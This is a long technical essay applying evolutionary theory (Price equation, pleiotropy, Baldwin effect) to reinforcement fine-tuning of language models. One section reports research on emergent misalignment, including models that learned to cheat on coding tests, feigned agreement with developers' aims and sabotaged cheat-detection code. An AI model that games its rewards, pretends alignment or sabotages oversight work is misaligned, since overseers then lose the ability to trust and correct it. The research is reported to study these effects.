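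With $h^2 = 0.4$ this is −0.6 × 100 = −60, and adding the selection term leaves $h^2\,\text{Cov}(w,z)$, or 40.

Unlike the Price equation, this assumption can fail. If correct and wrong responses were equally long and the model's average length still grew by 20 tokens, $S$ would be zero and no value of $h^2$ would fit. Heritability also means something different here. For a breeder, it depends on the genes and the environment of the herd. If the −60 comes only from a small step, 0.4 measures the size of the step, and a developer could raise the "heritability" of length by raising the learning rate.

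### A different definition of fitness

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to GRPO but defines fitness differently, with $w$ as a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. A 300-token response has 300 tokens whichever version of the model writes it, so the transmission term is always zero for traits like length. If the four responses are the only ones the model can write, their fitnesses are 0.6, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.4, the covariance is 40, and selection accounts for the whole change.

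Both calculations are correct. The first treats the grader's verdict as fitness and measures how much of its effect the model kept, while the second only records which responses became more common. The choice between them matters most when their results differ, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy rose even though the rewards were random. A random grader rewards correct and wrong responses equally on average, so under the first definition essentially the whole gain counts as transmission. Under Soubki and colleagues' definition, it all counts as selection, even though the grader wasn't selecting for anything.

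The same ambiguity exists outside biology. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, gives the example of a transport planner. If the planner treats each new train traveller as the recruit of an existing one, growth in train travel is selection. If the planner instead traces each person to their mother, a driver's daughter who takes the train counts as a change in transmission. Frank also allows one descendant to have several fractional ancestors, much like Borgstede's degrees of parentage.

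Under Soubki and colleagues' definition, the transmission term can still be nonzero for traits inside the network, such as how strongly its activity represents some concept, because the same text may produce different activity after an update. They avoid this by measuring such traits at one layer and training only the layers after it.

To estimate the selection term, they sample responses from the current model and compute the probability of each one under the old and the new weights. They tested this on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with just a single letter between two tags. The trait was how far the model followed a user's wrong hint, and their estimates, added up over 100 updates, closely matched the measured change. The match shows that their samples were large enough to estimate the terms of the Price equation, but it can't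 confirm the equation itself, which would hold whatever the model did. The terms would be harder to estimate for long responses, because small changes per token can produce a few enormous probability ratios that dominate the average. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of 2.7.

### Frank's force-metric-bias law

The examples so far concern populations of responses. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts with a population of parameter settings instead, which for a neural network are complete sets of weights. He derives a formula that is meant to cover natural selection and most learning algorithms:

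$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The first part comes from the selection term. If fitness rises with a single parameter $\theta$ along a line of slope $f$, then $\text{Cov}(w,\theta) = f\,\text{Var}(\theta)$. With many parameters, $f$ becomes a list of slopes, called the force, and the variance becomes a matrix $M$, called the metric. The bias $b$ is the transmission term, and $\xi$ is random noise with an average of zero. As the population narrows to a single point, the slopes become the ordinary gradient, and the formula then describes an update to one set of weights. For the three cases that matter most here, the parts are:

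| | Natural selection | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric $M$ | Variances and covariances of the traits in the population | The learning rate, equal for all weights | The learning rate divided by the recent typical size of each weight's gradient |
| Force $f$ | Slope of fitness against each trait | Gradient of performance | Current gradient of performance |
| Bias $b$ | Changes between parents and offspring, such as directional mutation | None | Momentum, a push in the direction of past gradients |
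| Noise $\xi$ | Chance, such as genetic drift | Error from using a random batch of data | The same error, which Frank leaves out of his derivation for simplicity |

A trait's variance (the metric) can influence how much it changes more than its fitness slope (the force) does. Suppose a population has two uncorrelated traits. Trait A has a variance of 4 and a slope of 0.1, while trait B has a variance of 0.01 and a slope of 1. In one generation, selection changes A by 0.4 and B by only 0.01, although B affects fitness ten times as strongly. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would instead change A by 0.01 and B by 0.1, because it can move in any direction that has a slope, even if members of the population don't already differ in that direction, as selection requires.

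To the objection that a single set of weights has no variance, Frank argues that the update depends only on the values of $M$, $f$, $b$ and $\xi$, whether they come from a population or from an engineer's choice. This is true of any one step, but not of how the metric changes over many steps. As Frank notes, strong selection uses up a population's variance and so slows further progress, whereas a learning rate stays where the developer sets it.

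The selection among responses is the part of reinforcement fine-tuning that looks most like selection in the evolutionary sense. In Frank's law it would be hidden inside $f$, because the algorithm uses scored responses to estimate the gradient. If the model's responses become less varied, $f$ shrinks and $M$ doesn't have to change.

### When an optimiser simulates evolution

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer thinks the law is too general. In *Direct From Darwin* (2026), he calls it "taxonomic rather than generative" because it sorts the parts of an algorithm under headings but doesn't show which fitness function or mode of reproduction would produce that algorithm. He also objects that Frank adds the noise term instead of deriving it from genetic drift.

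Grimmer starts with a large population that reproduces asexually. Each genome is a list of continuous numbers, and fitness $F$ depends only on the genome, not on what others in the population are like. Every birth adds a random mutation with variance $\mu^2$ in each direction and no preferred direction. If the population forms a narrow bell curve around $\theta$ with variance $\sigma^2$, its average moves each generation by

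$$\sigma^2\, \nabla \log F(\theta)$$

This is gradient ascent with the variance as the learning rate. The objective is the logarithm of fitness, so if training maximizes the average reward, one more point of reward corresponds to about 2.7 times as many offspring. Random batches of training data correspond to an environment that changes between generations.

The learning rate doesn't stay constant, because mutation adds $\mu^2$ to the variance every generation. The descendants of a single individual have variances of $\mu^2$, then $2\mu^2$, then $3\mu^2$. To keep the curve narrow, the simulation follows only a randomly chosen part of the population. The average of that part differs from the average of the whole by a random amount, which is genetic drift, and its variance equals the variance removed:

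$$\nu_g^2 = \mu^2 - (\sigma_{g+1}^2 - \sigma_g^2)$$

Here $\nu_g^2$ is the variance of the noise the simulation must add to each weight in generation $g$. With $\mu^2 = 0.01$, a constant learning rate requires a variance of 0.01. If the learning rate falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the required variance is 0.02. If it rises by 0.01, no noise is needed, and it can't rise any faster because mutation doesn't supply variance quickly enough. Grimmer calls simulations that obey this rule Darwinian Lineage Simulations. Each run follows one lineage, and the whole population can in principle be reconstructed from many runs by weighting each in proportion to its accumulated fitness.

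The rule's formula ignores the variance that selection removes near a fitness peak. With a mutation rate of zero and a constant learning rate, the formula requires no noise, so plain gradient descent seems to qualify. But the small losses of variance add up. If selection removes about 1% of the variance in the first generation, half of it is gone after about 100 generations, and only mutation could have kept the learning rate constant.

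For a constant learning rate, Grimmer's result matches the earlier one by Whitelam and colleagues. He objects that they took their rule for accepting mutations from statistical physics. Under their rule, a falling learning rate would require the "temperature" of evolution or the mutation rate to fall on a schedule, whereas under his it only means the simulation follows a narrower part of the population.

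Adam has to be changed to fit Grimmer's scheme for two reasons. First, its metric depends on the current gradient, but the simulation has to fix the variance before it computes where the selected part of the population will land, so the altered version uses only earlier gradients. Second, momentum keeps the weights moving even when the current gradient is zero, whereas a population without selection can only drift in Grimmer's model. He therefore turns the momentum into extra variance along the direction of past progress, which strengthens the current gradient when it agrees with that direction and has no effect when the two are at right angles. Both the altered version and ordinary Adam succeeded on a standard two-dimensional test problem with a narrow curved ridge.

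Frank's law counts momentum as bias, which can be any systematic change between parents and offspring. Grimmer's model excludes momentum because it allows only mutations with no preferred direction. Real mutations do have some biases, so that restriction is stricter than nature. But nothing in biology seems to push mutations in whichever direction recently raised fitness, as momentum does.

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with Adam or one of its variants, without adding this kind of noise, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't meet Grimmer's conditions. A run that met them would simulate selection among sets of weights, which is a separate matter from whether the model's responses undergo selection.

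### What an identity can establish

Biologists value the Price equation for its generality. *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, which applies it to body mass in a wild bird population, describes it as true in all situations. The equation would therefore hold for a training step whether or not training is Darwinian, so the fact that it holds is not evidence that training is Darwinian.

If the developer deleted the model after the grader scored the four responses and installed an unrelated one that happened to average 290 tokens, the selection term would still be +100 and the transmission term would still be −60. The equation would still balance exactly, even though the new model inherited nothing from the old one and the scores had no effect on it.

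According to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), Price regarded selection as distinct from reproduction and heredity, so it could apply to inanimate objects. To apply selection in this sense, we only need an earlier population, a later one, a trait value for every member, and a rule that assigns each later member to an earlier one. Training meets these requirements, but so does replacing one model with another.

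We also can't use the Price equation to decide whether a particular algorithm counts as selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) includes stochastic gradient descent among the forms of cumulative selection and mentions the objection that the gradient biases its variation. The Price equation holds whether or not that objection is right. Frank acknowledges this limit, describing his law as "simply a notational partition of change" whose value lies in the connections it reveals. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), he adds that such partitions have no causal meaning without further assumptions.

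The equation is useful mainly because it shows which quantities to measure. If a model's average response length has stopped changing, correct responses may no longer be longer than wrong ones, or they may still be longer while a KL penalty cancels the effect. The total change is zero in both cases, but the selection term is zero only in the first. In the second case, removing the penalty would let the length grow again, so a developer who wanted shorter responses would have to change the rewards or the problems.

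A causal reading requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Biologists can rarely rerun a generation, but a developer can restore the saved weights and repeat a step. In the example, the developer could repeat the update many times, assigning the two rewards to responses at random. The selection term would average zero. If the model's responses still became 10 tokens shorter on average, that change would not depend on which responses the grader preferred. The breeder's equation would need an extra constant, $R = h^2S - 10$, and since $R$ is 40 and $S$ is 100, the heritability would be 0.5 instead of 0.4. The developer could then use the corrected equation to predict the change in length on new batches. Because that prediction could be wrong, its success would be evidence about how training works.

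## Shared weights as pleiotropy: effects on behaviours that were not scored

A grader may score only arithmetic, but each update changes weights that the model also uses to write poems and give medical advice. The Price equation includes any spillover from other prompts in its transmission term but doesn't predict it. To predict it, we need to know how the weights link one behaviour to another.

Geneticists face a similar problem because of pleiotropy. *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis* (Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues, 2008) defines it as a single gene controlling several distinct and seemingly unrelated traits. One change then has many effects, unlike in hitchhiking, where separate features become common together because the same rewarded responses happened to contain them.

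### Lande's equation

Russell Lande's equation predicts how several traits change together over one generation:

$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf z} = G\beta$$

*Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) gives the standard definitions of $\beta$ and $G$. The vector $\beta$ contains the selection gradients, which measure how strongly relative fitness depends on each trait when the other traits stay the same. The matrix $G$ has the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits elsewhere. Pleiotropic genes are one source of these covariances.

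Suppose large animals in some species tend to be slow for genetic reasons. Body size and running speed each have a variance of 1, their covariance is −0.6, and the selection gradients are 0.5 for size and 0.2 for speed. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.38 \\ -0.10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Among animals of the same size, the faster ones leave more offspring, yet the population gets slower. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* divides a change like this into a direct and an indirect response. For speed, the direct response is +0.2 and the indirect response, through size, is −0.3. A biologist who measured only speed would predict the wrong direction. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, correlations with unmeasured traits sometimes cause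 this in natural populations.

### The gradient inner product

We can derive the counterpart for a network from the REINFORCE update. If training reinforces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with advantage $A$ and learning rate $\eta$, the weights change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

For a small step, the log-probability of any other response $y'$ to any other prompt $x'$ changes by its own gradient times this change in the weights:

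$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x') \approx \eta A\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x'),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if the weight changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely on balance, and negative if they make the other less likely.

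For example, a tiny model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, decides whether to answer step by step. Its score is $a + bf$, where $f$ is 1 for a maths problem, 0 for a history question and −2 for a request for a poem. Both weights start at zero, so the probability of a step-by-step answer is 50% for every prompt, and the gradient of its log-probability is $(0.5,\ 0.5f)$. The model answers the maths problem step by step and gets an advantage of 1. With a learning rate of 0.4, both weights rise to 0.2:

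| Prompt | Inner product with the maths gradient | Probability from the formula | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | +0.50 | 61.1% | 59.9% |
| History question | +0.25 | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Poem | −0.25 | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The grader scored neither the history question nor the poem, but the model now answers one of them step by step more often and the other less often.

For a whole batch, we can collect the inner products in a matrix $K$ and the advantages in a list $\mathbf a$. The log-probabilities then change by $\eta K \mathbf a$, which has the same form as $G\beta$. The resemblance is more than formal. If we made many copies of the weights and added independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight, the covariance between two log-probabilities across the copies would be about $\sigma^2$ times their entry in $K$. So $K$ is, up to a constant, the $G$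 matrix of the population that evolution strategies would create. A natural population's $G$ instead depends on which variants it happens to contain. (With Adam, each weight's contribution to the inner product also has to be multiplied by that weight's own step size.)

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland's more detailed version of the formula, which separates the effect of the softmax from a term that measures how strongly the weights link the scores on two prompts. Applying the replicator equation to each prompt separately assumes that this term is zero between different prompts.

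*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, when the steps are small, learning one example affects a second as much as learning the second affects the first. This is because the effect depends on the inner product of the two examples' gradients, which is the same in either order. Barzdukas and colleagues found an extreme case of mutual interference in their experiment with the labels Alice and Bob, where rewarding answers under either label made the model refuse under the other. They found the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the labels with two kinds of question.

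### Penalties that spread to correct responses

A negative advantage reverses the sign of every effect, so penalising a wrong response also makes similar responses less likely. Wrong solutions to a maths problem often share most of their steps with correct ones, so penalising them can make the correct solutions less likely too. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this effect in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They generated eight responses per question, kept the questions with both correct and wrong responses, and made a single GRPO update for each question, starting from the original weights each time.

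For many questions, the log-probability of the correct responses barely rose, and in one model it often fell. When Deng and colleagues set the negative advantages to zero, many of the increases were several times larger. The increases were smallest when the wrong responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. Their analysis attributes the effect to inner products between the network's internal representations of correct and wrong responses. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. There too, the harm is greater when wrong responses resemble correct ones. It is also greater when the model assigned the wrong responses low probability.

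Penalising an unlikely response can make the correct one less likely, even when the two have nothing in common. Suppose a model chooses among three options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, each with its own score. Penalising the 10% option lowers its score and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities. Per unit of learning rate, the probabilities then change by +0.144, −0.018 and −0.126. The 30% option loses probability even though it was not penalised and may be the correct answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. In Zhu and colleagues' example, by contrast, the penalised token was the most probable one, and both alternatives gained probability. On-policy training limits squeezing because the model seldom samples unlikely responses.

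Even so, developers should not ignore failures. When Deng and colleagues trained a maths model without negative advantages, its average score was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. They improved on GRPO by reducing the penalty only on the tokens in wrong responses that most lowered the probability of correct responses.

### Forgetting other abilities

Fine-tuning on one task can also damage unrelated abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether reinforcement causes less of it than imitation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, either by imitating answers from an outside source or with GRPO, using 0/1 rewards and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and older abilities. The models trained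 with GRPO kept nearly all their performance on six unrelated benchmarks, while those trained by imitation to the same accuracy on the new task lost a substantial amount.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained much less, 34 to 58% in the image experiment, depending on how they measured it.

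They also separated the effect of using the model's own responses from that of penalising failures. Training with REINFORCE on correct responses alone caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO, which here used right and wrong answers written by others, behaved like ordinary imitation. Using the model's own responses therefore seems to have protected the older abilities. A possible reason is that unlikely tokens produce larger gradients. For a choice between two tokens, the gradient with respect to the chosen token's score is one minus its probability, so a token with a probability of 1% produces a gradient of 0.99, and one with a probability of 90% a gradient of only 0.1. A model's own responses consist mostly of likely tokens, whereas outside demonstrations contain more unlikely ones, which cause larger changes and larger side effects.

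Shenfeld and colleagues also give a proof that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the perfect policy closest to the base model. This result describes full imitation of the filtered responses better than it describes the ordinary softmax gradient. In the earlier example, two correct methods started at 20% and 10%. The closest perfect policy keeps their two-to-one ratio and diverges from the base model by 1.20 nats, but the ordinary gradient ends with only the more common method, at 1.61 nats. On-policy training may still stay closer to the base model than imitation usually does, but it doesn't always find the closest solution.

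Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge this more directly in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that imitation causes so much forgetting mainly because developers choose its settings for performance on the new task. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the tool-use score by 1.03 points, equivalent to one question out of 97, and preserved 9.27 points on other abilities. With Llama 3.1 8B, one imitation run matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, and Joshi and colleagues re-examined later papers rather than those runs, so the studies don't flatly contradict each other. But the new results show that a model can learn from outside answers and still retain its abilities. An on-policy method was less sensitive to the choice of settings, though it too could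 cause a lot of forgetting if tuned only for the new task.

Distance from the base model may not be the whole explanation either. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted almost exactly the same distance, by a measure other than KL divergence, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept more of its original circuits under reinforcement than under imitation, but learned the new task more slowly.

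How much a model forgets also depends on the demonstrations it imitates. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model forgot far more than a Qwen model after both imitated solutions written by a larger Qwen model. On one difficult science benchmark, the Qwen student even beat models trained with reinforcement. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if the student also learns their incidental style.

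### How many weights change

Reinforcement might disturb other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does because it changes fewer weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training and found that reinforcement had changed about 5 to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85 to 94%. When they repeated two reinforcement runs but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models.

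Again, the source of the responses seemed to matter most. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own successful responses, changed only about 9% of the weights in one run. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, changed over 90% when the responses were unlike the model's own.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding, however. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears in this format. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 for the change to register, which takes about 80 steps in the same direction if each step is one millionth. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, the model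 performed equally well and the sparsity vanished.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that each step of reinforcement training on a 30-billion-parameter model changed only 0.6 to 0.7% of the bfloat16 weights but over 99.4% of the high-precision copies from which they are derived. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted changes to bfloat16 weights, allowing for rounding, and found that reinforcement still left 36 to 92% of them unchanged, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that reinforcement makes many small changes rather than a few isolated ones.

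Mukherjee and colleagues also found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. They suggest that the base model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. Rounding could explain some of this overlap, because small weights cross the rounding threshold most easily in any run. Runs that change the same weights may also learn different solutions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) concludes that separately trained models strengthen different shortcuts for the same task, with changes at right angles to each other.

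The number of changed weights is a poor measure of pleiotropy. In the tiny model above, weight $a$ affects every prompt, so changing it alone would alter all of the model's behaviour. The effects of a billion small changes, however, can cancel out on an unrelated prompt.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

The best-known side effects of fine-tuning concern a model's apparent values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including wishes to harm people or take over the world, while a version trained on secure code did not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this "emergent misalignment" occurred in 20% of responses to eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but in only 6%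 of responses to 48 questions chosen in advance. The model learned by imitating supplied code, so the result shows how far the effects of narrow training can spread, but not that reinforcement has the same effect.

In a study reported in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, through either extra training documents or the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also became willing to cooperate with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

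Changing the training prompt largely prevented this spread. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. The inner product formula makes this plausible, because the gradient depends on the prompt as well as the response. Cheating against instructions may rely more than permitted cheating does on features that the model also uses for malicious behaviour.

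Other researchers have had similar but less reassuring results with such prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Tan and colleagues in which the method reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions experiments outside emergent misalignment in which the method made two of six models more compliant with direct requests for the unwanted behaviour.

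Emergent misalignment is also less general than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each, and had them complete 240 unfinished sentences. In one sentence, the speaker had been betrayed. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker ended the friendship after it was trained on secure code, and that the speaker went after the betrayer with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. But only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with over 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned on both seeds.

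In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore describe the effect as a result of overtraining and recommend stopping early. They count a stopping point as safe if misalignment is not statistically significantly different from that after training on secure code, so a small increase could still be present.

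*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor features of the data had large effects. A few harmless examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but largely because of differences in response length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores depend substantially on the judge and the threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect has been reproduced too often to dismiss, but a percentage from one model and one judge is weak evidence of how common it is.

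Researchers still dispute why such narrow training spreads so far. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the network's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted that activity in similar directions on training and test prompts. These findings are consistent with the inner product formula, which implies that side effects follow links already in the model.

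### Modules and the cost of side effects

In theory, pleiotropy can be very costly. Ronald Fisher imagined an organism as a point in a space with one dimension per trait, where fitness falls with distance from an optimum. In this geometric model, which *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes, every mutation can affect all traits. Let $d$ be the distance to the optimum and $r$ the length of the mutation. The mutation helps only if it moves the organism towards the optimum by more than $r^2/2d$, to make up for its sideways movement. With many traits $n$, the movement towards the optimum is roughly normal with standard deviation $r/\sqrt n$, so the chance of an improvement is

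$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt n}{2d}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $r$ is a fifth of $d$, the chance is about 31% with 25 traits, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* calls the resulting slowdown a "cost of complexity", although it finds that more complex organisms take larger steps when the optimum keeps moving.

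A gradient step largely avoids this cost for the behaviours the grader scores. The update adds up the effects on all the scored responses, so a small enough step raises their expected reward. The sum contains no terms for other behaviours. If an unscored ability is already near its best, almost any change will make it worse, and Fisher's argument applies in full.

Pleiotropy seems to hinder adaptation in real organisms less than Fisher's model implies. Günter Wagner and Jianzhi Zhang argued in a 2011 review that most genes affect only a small share of an organism's traits, usually in related groups. Zou and colleagues similarly proposed that the genes of early worm embryos form partly overlapping modules, connected by a small proportion of highly pleiotropic genes. Modularity lets natural selection change one part of the body without harming another. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell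 and developmental biology* gives the example of wings and legs, which could adapt to flight and walking although they share an underlying structure. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* explains that even a mutation with many effects can be less disruptive if those effects are correlated, because it then acts along only a few independent dimensions.

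A network can be modular in effect even if it uses every weight for every prompt. Two random directions in a space of a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so gradients for unrelated tasks need not interfere. Interference requires the tasks to share features inside the network. The earlier results suggest that the amount of sharing varies widely, since some models kept their other abilities almost intact while others changed their answers to moral questions after learning to write bad code.

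The closest biological parallel may come from yeast. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* studied hundreds of mutants that had adapted to one laboratory environment. Their mutations influenced only a few traits that mattered for fitness there, but had side effects in other environments that differed from mutant to mutant. Two models could likewise earn the same reward in training and behave differently on prompts not used in training.

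Effects on other prompts are also the purpose of training, though. Rewarding the answer 408 to 17 × 24 would be almost useless if it didn't also help with 18 × 23. In the formula, this help comes from positive inner products between different prompts. If these were all zero, the model would learn each answer separately, as if filling in a table. A developer who weakened every link between prompts to prevent side effects would also make the model generalise less.

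## Whether training inherits what was acquired: Lamarckian and Baldwinian readings

A model that reasons for thousands of tokens can find an answer it couldn't have given immediately, much as an animal can learn things that aren't in its genes. The training update that follows might store the answer itself in the weights, which would be Lamarckian inheritance, or it might only make the model better at finding such answers, which would be Baldwinian.

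### Three modes of inheritance

*Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023) quotes two laws that the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed in 1809. The first is that use strengthens an organ and disuse weakens it, and the second is that offspring inherit these changes. Darwin partly agreed, and thought domestic animals had inherited some effects of use and disuse. Biologists largely dropped the idea once they understood genes, because they knew of no way for learned behaviour to get into them. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued that learning could steer evolution even if learned behaviour is not itself inherited. Individuals that can learn a useful skill leave more offspring, so the genes that help them learn it spread.

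Researchers who design evolutionary algorithms define the modes by what the algorithm scores and what it copies. Suppose an individual starts life with a genome $g$, and learning produces an improved version $g'$:

| Mode | What selection scores | What offspring inherit, before mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian (no learning) | $g$ | $g$ |
| Baldwinian | $g'$ | $g$ |
| Lamarckian | $g'$ | $g'$ |

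"Darwinian" is a narrow label here, since the Baldwin effect also needs nothing beyond natural selection.

*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) quotes John Maynard Smith's two-stage account of the Baldwin effect. First, the individuals that learn best leave the most descendants. Then, if the best thing to learn stays the same for long enough, genes that fix it in advance may spread, making the skill innate. The result looks Lamarckian, but selection had to find those genes without any information from the learners about what they had learned.

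### A needle in a haystack

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated an extreme case of the effect. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can fix its connection as present (1), fix it as absent (0), or leave it open (?). Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible networks improves fitness. During its life, an organism tries random settings for its open connections and keeps them if they produce the right network.

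Without learning, an organism with 19 of the 20 genes correct is no fitter than one with none, but with learning it has a large advantage. Suppose an organism gets 1,000 tries at finding the right network. If all 20 connections are open to learning, its chance of success is about 0.1%. If ten genes are correct and the other ten connections are open, each try succeeds with a probability of 1/1,024, and the chance over a lifetime is 62%. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

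In the simulation, the learning population found the right network after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. Finding it once would not have been enough, because mating breaks up rare combinations of genes. Without learning, an organism with the right network had on average fewer than one offspring that also had it, and with learning it had more than one. The last few connections tended to stay open to learning, because an organism could set them in a handful of tries and gained little from having them fixed at birth.

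How much learning speeds up evolution depends on the starting population. Fernando and colleagues report a later finding that evolution was just as fast without learning as with it when half the genes started out correct and half incorrect. With Hinton and Nowlan's original mix, in which half the genes were open and the rest were evenly split between correct and incorrect, learning made evolution significantly faster.

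### When inheriting an improvement is a handicap

Lamarckian inheritance preserves what the parent learned, but it can lead to worse solutions than Baldwinian inheritance. In 1994, Darrell Whitley, Scott Gordon and Keith Mathias compared the two in genetic algorithms, with one step of local improvement as the "learning". On some problems, the Lamarckian version got stuck at the same inferior solution as the version without learning, while the Baldwinian version reached the best one. Their mathematical analysis covered only four-bit strings in an infinitely large population. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) proves a more general result.

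The benchmark scores a string of $n$ bits divided into blocks of length $k$. The score rises with the number of completed blocks of ones, counted from the left, but it falls as the first incomplete block fills with ones, until that block is complete. With $k = 4$, the block 0000 adds 3 points, 1000 adds 2, 1100 adds 1 and 1110 adds nothing, while 1111 adds at least 4. The algorithm keeps one parent, creates an offspring by flipping each bit with probability $1/n$, and replaces the parent if the offspring scores at least as well. In the two learning versions, a hill climber also improves each offspring by flipping single bits as long as the score rises.

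Suppose the parent is stuck at 0000. Without learning, a mutation has to flip all four bits at once. With Lamarckian inheritance, three flips are enough, because the hill climber makes the fourth. But if a mutation flips only two, the hill climber flips them back, and the next generation inherits 0000. With Baldwinian inheritance, the offspring 1100 gets the same score as 0000, because the hill climber would end up there, but it keeps its two ones. A later mutation can add the third. For any fixed $k$, the average number of rounds grows in proportion to $n^{k+1}$ without learning, $n^k$ with Lamarckian inheritance and only $n^2$ with Baldwinian inheritance.

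This leaves out the evaluations used in learning. If each step of the hill climber takes $n$ evaluations, the Baldwinian version needs on the order of $n^4$ evaluations for any block length, and the other two need at most about $n^{k+1}$. The Baldwinian version therefore needs more evaluations than the others at $k = 2$, about as many at $k = 3$, and fewer from $k = 4$ upwards.

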